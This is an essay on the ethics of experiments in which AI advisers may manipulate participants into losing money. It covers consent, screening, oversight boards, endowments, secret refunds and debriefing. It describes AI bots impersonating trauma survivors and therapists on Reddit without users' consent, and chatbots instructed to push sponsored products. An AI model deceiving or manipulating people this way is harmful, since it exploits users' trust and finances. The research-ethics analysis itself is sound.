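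Medical researchers sometimes deliberately infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) compares these "challenge studies" with social research that exposes people to something harmful, such as misinformation. The medical frameworks it reviews allow deliberate exposure only if researchers show that no other method would answer the question, use the lowest dose that works, protect third parties and obtain informed consent.

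These conditions are easy to apply to financial losses. The lowest dose would be the smallest loss that people take seriously, and third parties would include a partner or child who depends on the participant's money. If no other method could show how people respond to losing their own savings, the medical comparison would support a small loss. But volunteers in an infection study know what the researchers are exposing them to, and that knowledge doesn't prevent infection, whereas manipulation may work much less well on people who expect it. The comparison therefore supports disclosed losses better than it supports concealed manipulation.

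Gambling research provides a more direct precedent. In a board-approved Canadian study, *Cashless gambling and the pain of paying* (2021), Limbrick-Oldfield, Chua and colleagues gave participants C$40 to play a real slot machine in their laboratory. Participants had to keep playing for a short period unless they ran out of credit. They then received half of their remaining credit as a cash bonus, up to C$50.

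| Balance at the end | Cash bonus |
|---|---|
| C$0 | C$0 |
| C$20 | C$10 |
| C$40 | C$20 |
| C$100 or more | C$50 |

Participants could therefore finish at most C$20 worse off than if they had broken even. In the second experiment, some of them first earned the C$40 by identifying letters on a screen, at 20 cents per correct answer. After 200 correct answers they received the cash, put it in a wallet, purse or pocket, and then gambled with it. These people could lose money they had worked for, although they knew from the start that it was meant for the slot machine. The researchers gave an ethical reason for limiting the bonus, but it concerned the chance of a large jackpot rather than the risk of losses.

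This study shows that a board will accept real, disclosed losses in some circumstances, but not that it would accept them in an AI manipulation experiment. Every participant had played slot machines in the previous three months, so they were used to losing money this way, whereas few people regularly lose money to a dishonest adviser. The participants also knew they were gambling, and nobody in the room was urging them to bet more. A complete ban on harmful outcomes is therefore stricter than accepted practice elsewhere, but easier to defend when the researcher hides the cause of the loss.

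### Is agreeing to a maximum loss enough?

Participants who are told only the maximum loss agree to its size without knowing how likely it is, or that the researcher has arranged for somebody to make it more likely. A person who reads "you may lose up to $6 on your investment" will probably think of ordinary market risk. Suppose 20% of people choose the bad fund on their own and 60% do so after talking to the adviser. The average loss rises from $1.20 to $3.60, while the maximum stays the same. A researcher might argue that participants who accept a possible $6 loss have consented to losing $6, whatever causes it, but that would be reasonable only if the maximum were all they needed to know.

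Consent to a known maximum loss is much stronger if participants also know that the adviser may try to mislead them, though they needn't know which tactics it will use. The table below estimates how an American board would probably respond to different combinations.

| Possible loss | What participants know in advance | Probable response |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a small endowment | The maximum loss, and that the adviser may mislead them | Approval, perhaps as exempt research |
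| A few dollars of their own | The maximum loss, and that the adviser may mislead them | Possible approval if an endowment could not answer the question |
| Hundreds of dollars of their own | The maximum loss, and that the adviser may mislead them | Probable refusal, although no rule forbids it |
| A few dollars of their own | Only the maximum loss | Probable refusal |
| Any amount of their own | Neither | Almost certain refusal |

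Warning participants makes the second design more acceptable but less like a real fraud, where the victim gets no warning. A researcher who wants to impose a substantial loss on unsuspecting participants has no obvious way to get approval.

### Screening out vulnerable people

The Common Rule lists people with impaired decision-making capacity and those who are economically or educationally disadvantaged among the groups who may be vulnerable to undue influence. If a study is likely to include them, the researcher must add safeguards. The rule doesn't require researchers to exclude them, but exclusion is the simplest safeguard, and gambling researchers use it. Limbrick-Oldfield and colleagues interviewed volunteers by telephone and turned away anyone who scored above seven on a questionnaire about problem gambling. They also excluded people who had ever sought treatment for gambling, barred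 themselves from gambling venues, or been hospitalised for psychiatric reasons. All participants received information about slot machine myths and local help for gambling problems.

An AI manipulation experiment would need different questions, which could cover missed bills, large debts, gambling problems and recent experience of fraud. The Common Rule allows a board to approve asking these questions before a person has consented, as long as the researcher gets the answers by talking or writing to that person. This timing matters because someone who learns during the consent process that they can earn $50 has a reason to hide a debt.

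William & Mary also expects researchers to exclude, before the consent stage, people who might refuse if they knew the study's true purpose. It isn't obvious how to do this without revealing the purpose. Researchers could ask volunteers about several kinds of research, including studies in which a computer tries to mislead them, and invite only those willing to take part in that kind.

A researcher could partly fill the gap that screening leaves in the evidence by having the excluded people go through the same conversation with no money at stake. If they followed the adviser more often than other participants did under the same conditions, this would suggest that the main study underestimated the danger to them, although it would not show how they behave when they could lose money that matters to them.

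### Who reviews the researchers?

The Common Rule applies only to research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. It generally does not cover a study that a company pays for itself, even if the participants live in the United States.

Several organisations have set up their own ethics bodies outside the IRB system. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) lists bodies at Microsoft Research, created in 2013, and Google DeepMind, created in 2019. Google DeepMind's Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee, an internal board chaired by independent academics, oversaw Akbulut and colleagues' experiments.

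A board under the Common Rule must have at least five members, including one with no other connection to the institution, and members can't review projects in which they have a conflicting interest. A company can adopt the same standards or stricter ones. Outside chairs probably give Google DeepMind's board more independence than a single outside member would. But no federal agency has to check how a private board reaches its decisions. The company may not want evidence that its product manipulates people, but it has even more reason to avoid headlines about taking participants' money, so a ban on real harm protects the company as well as the participants.

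One remedy is to have two boards review the same study. An ethics committee at the University of Oxford and a separate board at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, both approved the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Both accepted a design in which participants agreed to take part in a study but the researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

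Sen and colleagues describe a University of Zurich experiment, which became public in 2025, in which researchers used AI bots to argue with users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. No one on the forum knew about the experiment or had consented to it. The bots posed as real people, including rape survivors and therapists, and tailored their arguments to what individuals had written online. They posted about 1,700 comments in 404 discussions. Moderators and Reddit officials condemned the study.

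Nobody had any money at stake, so even a complete ban on financial losses would not have prevented this experiment. The users lost the chance to refuse or withdraw, because they didn't know there was a study. The other experiments described here measured AI persuasion with people who had agreed to take part, so it is hard to argue that such research can't be done with consent.

The same method would be far more dangerous on an investing forum. If a bot persuaded readers to buy a bad fund, the researchers could not set a maximum loss, exclude people in debt or find out who had followed the advice.

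## Can losing the researcher's money stand in for losing one's own?

An ethics board is unlikely to let participants risk their own money unless the researcher can show that participants would treat money provided by the study differently. In the clearest experiment, people guarded $20 much more closely after having it for a week than when they had just received it. Other experiments found a small difference or none. Almost all of this evidence comes from lotteries and games in which nobody tried to mislead the participants.

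### Windfalls and smaller gains

Participants may be careless with an endowment because it cost them nothing. *Windfall Gains and House Money* compares such windfalls with money that people won by taking a risk. Windfalls consistently made people more willing to take risks, while earlier winnings did so much less often. Researchers call both the "house-money effect", but an endowment is a windfall, so the better-supported finding applies to it.

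Participants may also merge the loss with the endowment. Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson proposed this explanation in 1990, and *Why are gainers more risk seeking* describes it. People tend to subtract a loss from an earlier gain if the loss is no bigger. A participant who receives $10 and loses $6 would then feel they had gained $4.

Economists write a gamble as (*X*, *p*; *Y*, 1 − *p*), meaning the amount *X* with probability *p* and the amount *Y* otherwise. If *X* and *Y* are losses and the researcher provides an endowment *A*, a participant who merges the endowment with the losses sees the gamble (*X* + *A*, *p*; *Y* + *A*, 1 − *p*). Suppose the adviser's fund in the $10 study has a 60% chance of losing $6 and a 40% chance of losing nothing.

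| How the participant sees the fund | 60% chance | 40% chance |
|---|---|---|
| As a loss, separate from the endowment | −$6 | $0 |
| Merged with half of the endowment | −$1 | +$5 |
| Merged with the whole endowment | +$4 | +$10 |

The participant goes home with the same money in every row, but their choices can differ between rows because most people dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain (loss aversion). For example, an adviser might recommend a coin toss between losing $6 and winning $9 to a participant who feels losses twice as strongly as equal gains. If the participant sees the $6 as a loss, they refuse, because it would take a $12 gain to make up for it. If they merge it with the endowment, they compare a certain $10 with an even chance of $4 or $19, which averages $11.50, and they may well accept. The study would then overstate how easily the adviser could talk them into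 risking their savings.

People probably don't completely merge a loss with the money they have just been given. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre (2006), in *Averting risk in the face of large losses*, asked 107 students about two imaginary men. One won some money and lost part of it on the same day, while the other simply earned the difference. If people merged the gain and the loss completely, the two men would be equally happy, but 87 of the students thought the second man was happier. The students were guessing about other people's feelings, but their answers suggest that losing part of the money one has just received still feels like a loss.

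The problem may also be worse for some participants than for others. In a public goods game, people decide how much of their money to put into a fund that benefits the whole group. *Cognitive ability and the house money effect in public goods games* reports that people who scored low on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers, contributed more when the researcher had given them the money than when they had earned it. High scorers contributed the same amount either way. If financial advice works similarly, giving participants money to lose would distort the choices of people who accept the first plausible answer, and those people may also be the easiest for a manipulative adviser to mislead.

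### A comparison with real losses

The obvious test is to have the same people risk both kinds of money. Etchart-Vincent and l'Haridon (2011), in *Monetary incentives in the loss domain and behavior toward risk*, did this with 46 participants, who made choices about possible losses under three conditions:

- **Real losses.** The researchers picked one choice at random, carried it out and collected any loss, up to €20.
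- **Losses from an endowment.** Participants received money at the start of the session, and any loss came out of it.
- **Hypothetical losses.** Nobody paid anything.

Participants also made choices about real and hypothetical gains. The researchers promised not to keep any money they collected and asked the people who lost to choose a charity to receive it.

Participants were about equally willing to take risks in all three loss conditions, with no statistically significant difference between them. Their choices did differ between real and hypothetical gains, so the experiment could detect an effect of payment. This is the best direct evidence that losing an endowment can stand in for losing one's own money.

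However, the same result implies that imaginary losses would work just as well, which is hard to accept as a general rule. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre describe a 1990 experiment by Hogarth and Einhorn in which people became more cautious as the possible real loss rose from 10 cents to $10, but not when the money was imaginary. Since people can respond differently to real and imaginary losses, perhaps the real losses in Etchart-Vincent and l'Haridon's experiment didn't feel very real.

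The payments make this plausible. In the real-money session, the expected gain was about €5.80 and the expected loss about €3.80. Seventeen people lost money in that session, about €8 on average, and two of them lost the full €20. But participants were paid about €17 on average over the whole experiment, and only two of those 17 people ended it out of pocket, each by less than €5. If participants guessed that other payments would cover their losses, the real-loss condition was itself close to an endowment, and similar choices in the two conditions would be unsurprising.

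The experiment also had only 46 participants. A comparison of this kind with that many people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a modest one. All participants went through the real-loss session before the endowment session, so those who had just lost money might have gambled to win it back. Etchart-Vincent and l'Haridon checked for this and found no significant difference between the 17 participants who had lost money and the other 29, although a comparison of such small groups would detect only a large one.

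The experiment can show that the source of the money makes no large difference to how people gamble when losses are up to €20 and mostly covered by other earnings, but it can't show how people would treat a loss that leaves them poorer.

### Who volunteers to lose money?

Making the losses more real may leave a researcher with unusual participants. When Thaler and Johnson gave people a small chance of losing their own money, the volunteers were strongly biased towards risk-seeking, according to Etchart-Vincent and l'Haridon.

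Thaler and Johnson then made three changes to attract more cautious people. They cut the probability of a loss to 4%, told participants that anyone who lost could join another experiment to recover the money, and promised a bonus to anyone still behind after that. Cautious people did volunteer for this version, but it no longer involved real losses.

An AI manipulation experiment would probably have the same problem. If the recruitment notice says that people may lose their own money, it will put off cautious people, who might also be the most likely to check an adviser's claims. The study would then overestimate how often an AI system can cost people money. An endowment makes it safe to join, so it may give a more accurate picture of the general public than real losses would, even if it distorts participants' choices somewhat.

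The size of the endowment can matter too. In *Creating a Domain of Losses in the Laboratory* (2018), 60 students repeatedly chose between a certain loss of 56 cents and an uncertain loss that grew with the number of people who chose it. They began each round with either $2 or 56 cents but faced the same possible losses. In the first round, 40% of those who started with $2 took the certain loss, compared with 13% of those who started with 56 cents. When the endowments changed halfway through, a similar gap appeared and then faded within a few rounds.

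The larger endowment made people choose the safer option more often, the opposite of what the house-money effect predicts. The paper suggests that participants may at first have misjudged what the others would do. It concludes that endowments work well if researchers disregard the early rounds. That advice is of little use for most AI manipulation experiments, because participants make only one decision about money and there are no later rounds to analyze.

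### Paying people weeks ahead

Rosenboim and Shavit (2011), in *Whose money is it anyway?*, argue that people may not treat money they receive during an experiment as their own. They propose paying participants beforehand. By the day of the experiment, the payment should have mixed with the participants' other money.

*Is it my money or not?* (Cárdenas, De Roux and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 122 students. A randomly chosen group received their money 21 days early, and the others received it on the day of the experiment. The early group spent about 35% of it on average. Spending that much was associated with slightly more risk aversion, by about 0.3 standard deviations. A typical participant who had spent that much would accept a certain $3.35 in place of a 50% chance of $10, compared with $3.50 for one who had spent nothing. Cárdenas and colleagues call this a small and indirect house-money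 effect.

Bailey, Ramalingam and Stoddard (2022), in *Experimental (re)analysis of the house-money effect in a public goods game*, paid some participants $12.50 three weeks early. They signed a contract to come back with the $12.50 and repay anything they lost, so someone who earned $11 in the game would have to hand over $1.50. Overall, Bailey and colleagues found no house-money effect.

The early payment may not have made participants feel that the money was their own. Of the 42 people who answered questions about the money, only 13 had spent any, and only four had bought anything extra because of it. The instructions said participants didn't need to bring back the same notes and coins. Even so, in a pilot of the same design, 17 of the 23 people who had spent nothing said they felt obliged to return the original cash or that the money wasn't yet theirs. Participants used cash for only about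 a fifth of their small purchases, so it was easy to leave the $12.50 unspent. A bank transfer might mix with people's own money sooner.

Participants in the pilot also finished the game with an average of $2.64 more than their early payment, and they could always avoid a loss by contributing nothing. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether early payment changes generosity than of how people respond to losing money.

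In an earlier public goods experiment, Clark (1999, *House Money Effects in Public Good Experiments*) had some participants bring $8 of their own and returned it afterwards, which they had not been told to expect. Their contributions seemed no different from those of participants who had been given the money. But Harrison (2007, *House money effects in public good experiments*) reanalysed the data with methods that account for each person's behaviour over time, and did find an effect. When effects are this small, the conclusion can depend on the statistical method.

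### A week with twenty dollars

Morrison and Oxoby (2019), in *Asset Integration, Risk Taking and Loss Aversion in the Laboratory*, found a much larger difference. All 73 participants earned $20 in a quiz. Of these, 42 received the money just before the main task, which took place either on the same day as the quiz or a week later. The other 31 received it right after the quiz and had to come back a week later with $20 in cash, which they put in an envelope before making any choices.

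Everyone then made ten choices between keeping the $20 and entering a lottery that paid either $35 or $3.50. The chance of winning $35 rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Those who had just received their money switched to the lottery when the chance of winning was about 50% to 60%. Those who had brought cash from home waited until it was close to 80%. The lottery pays $22.40 on average at 60% and $28.70 at 80%, so people wanted a much better deal before risking money they had brought from home.

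The comparison is convincing because the two groups made similar choices in a hypothetical version of the task, and because people who came back after a week but weren't given their $20 until then behaved like those who did everything in one day. The delay alone therefore doesn't explain the result. All 31 people in the early group said they brought back different notes from the ones they had received, so they had apparently spent the original $20. Most of Bailey and colleagues' participants had not, which may be why the two experiments had different results. But Bailey and colleagues also found no effect among the 13 people who had spent some of the money, although 13 is too few to be conclusive.

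The longest delay between payment and possible loss was four months. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre paid students between €30 and €90 based on their quiz results, told them they might lose money in a later session, and had them sign a promise to return. At that session, they asked participants how it would feel to lose. In one group, 59% said it would be very painful because the money was theirs, and 21% expected no pain because it wasn't really their money. The experiment had no comparison group that received the money on the day of the session, so it can't show how much the delay changed people's choices.

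Prepaid money is still an endowment in one respect. Nobody in Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre's experiment could lose more than they had earned in the quiz, so nobody could end up poorer than before the study. But someone who has already spent the payment has to repay it from their wages or savings. This is partly why early payment makes a loss feel more like an out-of-pocket loss, and why the researcher still needs to exclude people who would struggle to repay.

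### Earnings, promises and debts

Making people work for an endowment is simpler than paying them early, but it doesn't seem to be enough to make them treat the money as their own. In a 2013 experiment, Morrison and Oxoby asked people to choose between a sum of money now and a larger sum in three weeks. People who had earned their money in a quiz chose much like people who had simply received it. Only those who had also kept their earnings for a week chose differently. In the 2019 experiment, both groups felt about equally entitled to their $20 (average ratings of 5.3 and 5.4 out of 7), but they treated it very differently. Asking people whether they feel entitled to an endowment therefore can't establish that it works like their own money.

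A researcher can also ask participants to repay their losses after the task, as Bailey and colleagues' contract required. The participants in Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre's lottery experiment had signed only a promise to return, yet everyone who lost money paid within a few days. But they knew the exact odds when they chose. Somebody who has lost $50 because an AI adviser deceived them has a much better reason to refuse. Many participants won't pay if the researcher explains the manipulation before collecting the debt, but if the explanation comes afterward, they hand over their money without knowing how they came to owe it.

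A laboratory could also let participants work off their debts. At 20 cents per correct answer, the rate in the Canadian slot machine study, a $6 debt would take 30 correct answers to repay. This protects people who have no cash to spare, but it turns a loss of money into a loss of time, which may not bother them in the same way. It also conflicts with their right to leave at any time, because a participant who owes half an hour's work isn't free to go.

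Morrison and Oxoby's envelope avoids most of these problems. Because participants hand over the cash before the task, the researcher never has to collect a debt and can return whatever is left at the end. The main drawback is dropouts. Of the 72 people who signed Bailey and colleagues' contract for early payment, 12 didn't come back. At that rate, a study that paid 300 people $50 each would lose $2,500. Across both versions of the experiment, the more loss-averse participants were slightly less likely to return, though the evidence for this was weak. If that pattern is real, early payment brings back a mild form of Thaler and Johnson's recruitment problem.

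### Bonuses that participants already hold

Most AI manipulation studies that put money at risk have used bonuses. A researcher can describe the same bonus as money participants may earn or as money they already have and may lose. Loss aversion suggests that the second description should make people guard the bonus more carefully. Some behavioural economists therefore recommend that employers pay bonuses in advance and take them back from staff who miss their targets.

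In *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025) tested loss-framed bonuses at 294 car dealerships, randomly choosing which received their sales bonuses before the results were in and which afterwards. The prepaid bonuses appeared to have substantial negative effects, although the estimates were imprecise.

People may still have minded losing a bonus they already held, perhaps so much that they changed their behaviour in ways the company didn't want. Dealerships also respond to bonuses over months of work, while somebody in an AI manipulation experiment makes a single choice. But the result is a reason not to assume that telling participants the money is already theirs will strengthen an incentive predictably.

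In an online study, the difference between the two descriptions may be mostly a matter of wording. The extra dollar in Akbulut and colleagues' finance experiment appeared only as a line on a screen. The £10 prizes in Schoenegger and colleagues' quiz were even more distant, because few participants could expect to win one. Morrison and Oxoby's participants felt entitled to their $20 but still risked it freely until they had taken it home. A sentence on a screen seems unlikely to create a stronger sense of ownership than cash earned in a quiz. A researcher could easily test this by telling half the participants that they have $10 and may lose $6, telling the other half that they have $4 and may earn $6, and comparing how often each group follows bad advice.

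### When the question is trust

In Morrison and Oxoby's lottery, participants knew the exact odds and only had to decide how much risk they would accept. Someone talking to an AI adviser has to decide whether to believe what it says. An endowment might affect these two decisions differently.

Suppose an adviser recommends a fund that will gain $2 if the adviser is honest and lose $6 if it isn't. Let *q* be the participant's confidence that the adviser is honest, and λ the weight they give to a dollar lost compared with a dollar gained. Following the advice looks worthwhile if

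2*q* > 6λ(1 − *q*).

Someone who merges the loss with the endowment may weigh gains and losses equally (λ = 1), and will follow the advice if they are more than 75% confident in it. Someone who treats the money as their own and weighs losses twice as heavily (λ = 2) needs to be about 86% confident. An endowment therefore changes the decisions only of people whose confidence falls between those two levels, and not of people who distrust the adviser or trust it completely.

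On this account, an endowment is most misleading when participants are only half convinced, as many probably are after a short chat with an adviser they have just met. Using one matters less if participants fully trust the AI system. In Gressel and colleagues' week-long experiment, where participants believed their partner was a person, an endowment might have been a fairly good substitute for people's own money.

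The formula treats confidence as fixed, but people may be harder to convince when their own money is at stake. They might search for the fund online, ask a friend or wait a day. A lottery with known odds gives them nothing to check, so lottery experiments can't measure this extra care and may underestimate the difference between how people treat an endowment and how they treat their savings. The experiments could also overestimate it, if participants who like and trust an adviser hardly think about the money.

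Comparing advised participants with unadvised ones removes part of the bias, as long as both groups receive the same endowment, because carelessness that affects both groups equally cancels out. The invented figures below show the percentage of people who choose the worse fund.

| Whose money is at risk | Without the adviser | With the adviser | Effect of the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher's | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
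| Participants' own, if they are equally careful in both groups | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Participants' own, if they are especially careful about advice | 20% | 30% | 10 points |

In the second row, an endowment makes everyone more careless but doesn't change the adviser's effect. In the third, it triples the effect. Researchers can't use the lottery and public goods experiments to determine which row is closer to the truth, because none of them included an adviser.

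Early payment is the most suitable available way to test this. A researcher could give every participant $20, paying half of them on the day and the other half a week early, and ask those paid early to bring the same sum to the session. Within each group, some participants would talk to the AI adviser and others would decide alone, all with the same maximum loss. If the adviser had much the same effect on both groups, a same-day endowment would probably be good enough for sums of that size. If it had much less effect on the group paid early, studies with same-day endowments would be overstating the influence of AI systems, and the researcher would have the evidence that an ethics board is likely to ask for before it considers a small out-of-pocket loss.

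## Does paying participants back undo the loss?

If an AI adviser talks a participant into losing $6, the researcher can return the $6 when the study ends. This make-whole payment seems to prevent lasting harm, but participants who expect it have little reason to guard their money. To keep the stakes real, the researcher has to keep the refund secret, which means misleading participants about what a bad choice will cost them.

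### Cancelled losses, equal pay and promised refunds

Paul Schoemaker cancelled losses that participants believed were real. In his 1990 experiment, as Etchart-Vincent and l'Haridon describe it, he announced at the start that seven randomly chosen people would end the session by playing a lottery in which they could lose money. After they played, he told them they would not lose anything.

Etchart-Vincent and l'Haridon call the procedure ingenious and ethically acceptable, since nobody lost money. They still object that it deceives participants, that it may make people distrust later experiments involving losses, and that other researchers may struggle to repeat it, because participants may not believe the threat. Disbelief would damage the results most. Researchers so rarely take money from participants that a sceptical person could guess the loss wasn't real, even if no researcher had ever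 deceived them.

Another method is to pay everyone the same amount, whatever they did. Yang, Grandel and colleagues (2025), in *A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security*, recruited 22 students to attack deliberately insecure websites. In one task, the researchers offered $5 for completing the first stage, $10 more for the second and $20 more for the third. Students could stop between stages and keep their winnings, but if they failed, they would lose everything they had won so far. A separate task offered $2 for each hidden "flag" they found. But everyone who finished the experiment received $50. The researchers explained afterwards that they had lied to create "a sense of pressure, risk, and reward".

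None of the 17 students in the final analysis stopped to protect their winnings. Yang and colleagues suggest that the students cared more about the challenge than the money, or that $50 was too little to worry about. Carrying on was also a good bet under the announced rules. A student with $5 who tried for another $10 would gain money on average if the chance of success was above one in three, and a student with $15 who tried for another $20 would gain if it was above 43%. Their persistence therefore doesn't show whether they believed they could lose the money.

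Paying everyone the same amount can even leave a participant with less than they would have earned. A student who completed all three stages and found all eight flags would have earned $51 from these rewards, a dollar more than the flat payment.

The honest alternative is to announce the refund in advance, but the losses are then no longer real, as Thaler and Johnson showed when they promised to let participants recover their losses.

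### Why a refund has to be a surprise

If a participant gives a refund the probability *r*, the expected cost of a $6 mistake is

$6 × (1 − *r*).

If the researcher announces a full refund, a bad choice costs participants nothing. A secret refund preserves the incentive only while participants hardly expect to get their money back, so it works only if they hold a false belief about their money. Each debriefing also teaches them that researchers return losses, which makes them more likely to expect a refund in the next study they join.

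As a compromise, a researcher could truthfully tell participants that a coin toss will decide whether each loss is refunded. This reduces the expected loss from $6 to $3, but half of the people who make the bad choice still lose the full $6, so the researcher might as well set the loss at $3 and refund nothing.

Economists don't excuse a secret refund just because it favours the participant. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) lists any mismatch between the announced and actual payment rules as deception. Participants in *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), an experiment on how advice from AI systems and people affects honesty, read that their decisions had real financial consequences and that the University of Amsterdam's ethics committee did not allow untruthful information. A researcher who had made that promise could not plan a secret refund without breaking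 it.

A researcher can hide a refund without saying anything false. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026), a review of 97 papers on how people make decisions with AI systems, cites one whose researchers told participants that "at least the top 50%" would receive a $2 bonus, and then paid it to everyone. The announcement was literally true, because everyone includes the top half. Similarly, a researcher could say "we will deduct any loss from your $10" and not mention a later refund. This would satisfy economists who object only to false statements. But participants would choose differently if they knew about the refund, which is why the researcher conceals it.

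### Why researchers have returned money

Full refunds seem to be rare in AI persuasion research, but Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, came close by letting people choose again. Each of their 2,012 participants picked an e-book, most with help from an AI shopping assistant. In some groups, the assistant had instructions to push certain "sponsored" books. Participants then chose whether to keep their book or take $1 in cash. After a debriefing that identified the sponsored books, they chose again, and this second choice determined what they received.

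About a third of participants initially kept their book. In the three groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade, the share who kept it fell by about five percentage points after the debriefing, or roughly one in seven of those who had wanted the book. It fell just as much in a group that had been warned from the start that the chatbot would promote some products, so its members evidently learned something new from the debriefing.

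Letting participants choose again is better than a refund in one respect, because they decide for themselves whether the manipulation left them worse off. Someone who is happy with a sponsored book can keep it. But the remedy was only partial, since participants could swap the book for a dollar but not for the book they would have picked without the assistant's influence.

The payments also went wrong unexpectedly. After collecting the data, Salvi and colleagues discovered they could not deliver the e-books, so they paid the retail price in cash to participants who had kept a book. Every book cost at least $2.99, and the average price in the catalogue was $7.40. Participants who switched to the dollar because they resented the manipulation therefore received at least $1.99 less than if they had kept the sponsored book. The researchers had not lied, but a remedy that depends on participants'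 choices can fail if the value of the options changes afterward.

Other researchers have returned money out of fairness. In *Dynamic modulation of social influence by indirect reciprocity*, participants believed their pay depended on their accuracy, but everyone received €15. The paper attributes this to the Italian Institute of Technology's guidelines on "fair reimbursement" for volunteers. The guidelines explain the equal pay, but not why the researchers told participants that it depended on accuracy. A flat fee announced in advance would have been equally fair, though it would have given participants no financial reason to try hard.

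Kaur and colleagues leave open whether researchers should pay as announced or pay everyone equally. They think that equal pay is kinder to people who perform badly, but that it may reduce effort. In a manipulation study, the people who perform badly are the ones the AI system misled, so the case for restoring their money is stronger than in an ordinary test of skill.

### What a refund leaves behind

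In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), some participants read a false description of the AI model they were using. The paper reports that the debriefing "fully reversed" the deception. Um (2024), in *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, denies that this is possible. A debriefing can correct a false belief, but it can't give people back the chance to refuse to take part.

Um similarly argues that money can offset a harm but doesn't cancel the wrong of deceiving someone disrespectfully. Payment may even insult them further by implying that their right to the truth could be bought. Um also doubts apologies that researchers plan in advance, because someone who is truly sorry would not intend to do the same thing in the next study.

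Um compares borrowing money with stealing it, where the difference is whether the owner gave permission. By that standard, a researcher who takes $6 from a participant through a hidden manipulation and returns it an hour later has done something closer to stealing, even though the participant's balance is the same in both cases.

Um accepts that a sufficiently important study can justify deceiving participants, and that compensation and debriefing may make the deception less objectionable. But Um argues against designing a study as if repayment were enough to justify the deception.

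A refund also can't undo what people felt or did before it arrived. Someone who believes for ten minutes that they have lost $6 may be briefly annoyed, but someone who believes it for a week may skip a meal or miss a payment. If the missing $6 leads to a $30 bank charge, returning the $6 leaves them $30 worse off. The researcher should therefore return the money before the participant leaves the session, or ask about any further costs and cover them.

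Embarrassment may last longer, because the debriefing tells people they were fooled. Guidelines from Centenary, an American college, recommend telling participants that the deception succeeded because of the experimenter's skill, not their gullibility, and checking that they feel no worse than before the study. This reassurance is harder to give if many other participants resisted the same AI adviser. A researcher could instead reassure participants with the actual figure, such as "six in ten people made the same choice".

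Under the same guidelines, researchers should confirm during the debriefing that what they said about compensation was accurate. A researcher who faked the loss can't do this. Participants have just learned that one of the researcher's statements about their money was false, and now they have to trust another.

### Would most participants mind?

A defender of secret refunds can reply that most people would accept the harm of losing $6 and getting it back within minutes for the sake of useful research. Some evidence for this comes from a survey of 1,209 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. In the survey, 78% said researchers should be allowed to give participants a false account of a study's purpose (Rahwan, Fasolo and Hauser, 2022, *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior*).

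The workers expected others to be less tolerant than they were. On average, those who had been deceived in earlier studies guessed that 55% of their fellow workers would agree, while the rest guessed 44%. Of those who had not been deceived, 31% thought deception would reduce their trust in researchers.

These answers are about false explanations of a study's purpose, which worried the workers less than almost any other kind of deception. They worried most about false feedback on themselves and being secretly recorded by researchers. A faked loss attributed to a participant's own choice is partly false feedback, because it leads people to believe they decided badly. So the 78% figure is probably too optimistic for a faked loss.

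Evidence on reactions to false feedback is more reassuring. In *Exploring the Ethics and Psychological Impact of Deception in Psychological Research*, neither false feedback nor deceptive instructions harmed participants' mood or their trust in psychological researchers, but unprofessional behaviour by the researcher did. So a refund that arrives late, or only after an argument, might do more harm than the original deception.

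People also seem to react calmly when the truth about the money is good news. In *Neural correlates of risky monetary decision-making impacting others*, participants made risky decisions that they thought would earn money for other people, including a stranger. The researchers then revealed that the stranger did not exist and gave the money to the participants, who could pass it on if they liked. The researchers reported informally that nobody expressed distress. But these participants gained money unexpectedly, and they had not just learned that an adviser had manipulated them.

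Even if a strong majority accepts the deception, a researcher can't answer somebody who objects by saying that most people don't, a difficulty Um also raises. If 78% of participants in a study of 500 accepted the deception, 110 would not, and the researcher would find out who they were only after deceiving them. Recruiting people who have already agreed to deception reduces the problem, and Salvi and colleagues did this with a screening option on Prolific. But people who agree to deception in general haven't necessarily agreed to a false loss.

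### People who leave before the debriefing

Online participants can leave by closing the browser, without having to walk past a researcher as they would in a laboratory. Someone who has just lost $6 has an obvious reason to leave, and if they do, they will miss both the explanation and the refund.

*On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* reviewed 42 published online studies of behaviour such as sharing and cooperation, all of which gave participants false information. Only 14 of the papers mentioned a debriefing, and none described a way of reaching people who left early. The reviewers then wrote to the papers' authors. Just over half replied, and all of them confirmed that they had not debriefed people who dropped out. None of the studies had a safeguard to ensure that participants could withdraw their data after learning about the deception. Some researchers had mentioned withdrawal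 on the consent form, but participants read it before they knew they would be deceived.

Missing the debriefing matters more when money is involved, because people who leave early keep believing they lost it. The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists who learn that a procedure has harmed a participant to take reasonable steps to minimise the harm. If a researcher can see from the records that someone lost $6 and left before the debriefing, the researcher has learned of such a harm. The compulsory quiz that Akbulut and colleagues added to their debriefing can't help these participants, because they leave before reaching it.

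The review of online studies covers several ways to debrief participants who leave early. A "leave the study" button can take them to the debriefing, but only if they click it instead of closing the window. A message that appears when the window closes is more reliable, although some browsers block it. The reviewers prefer collecting email addresses separately from the data or contacting people through the recruitment website. The website is better for a financial study because the researcher can usually send the refund through it too.

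Participants who reach the debriefing need a real choice about whether to withdraw their data. The University of Antwerp suggests a "click here" option at the end of an online survey. Davis observes on the blog of PRIM&R, a research ethics organisation, that withdrawal gives people back some control but also makes their participation meaningless.

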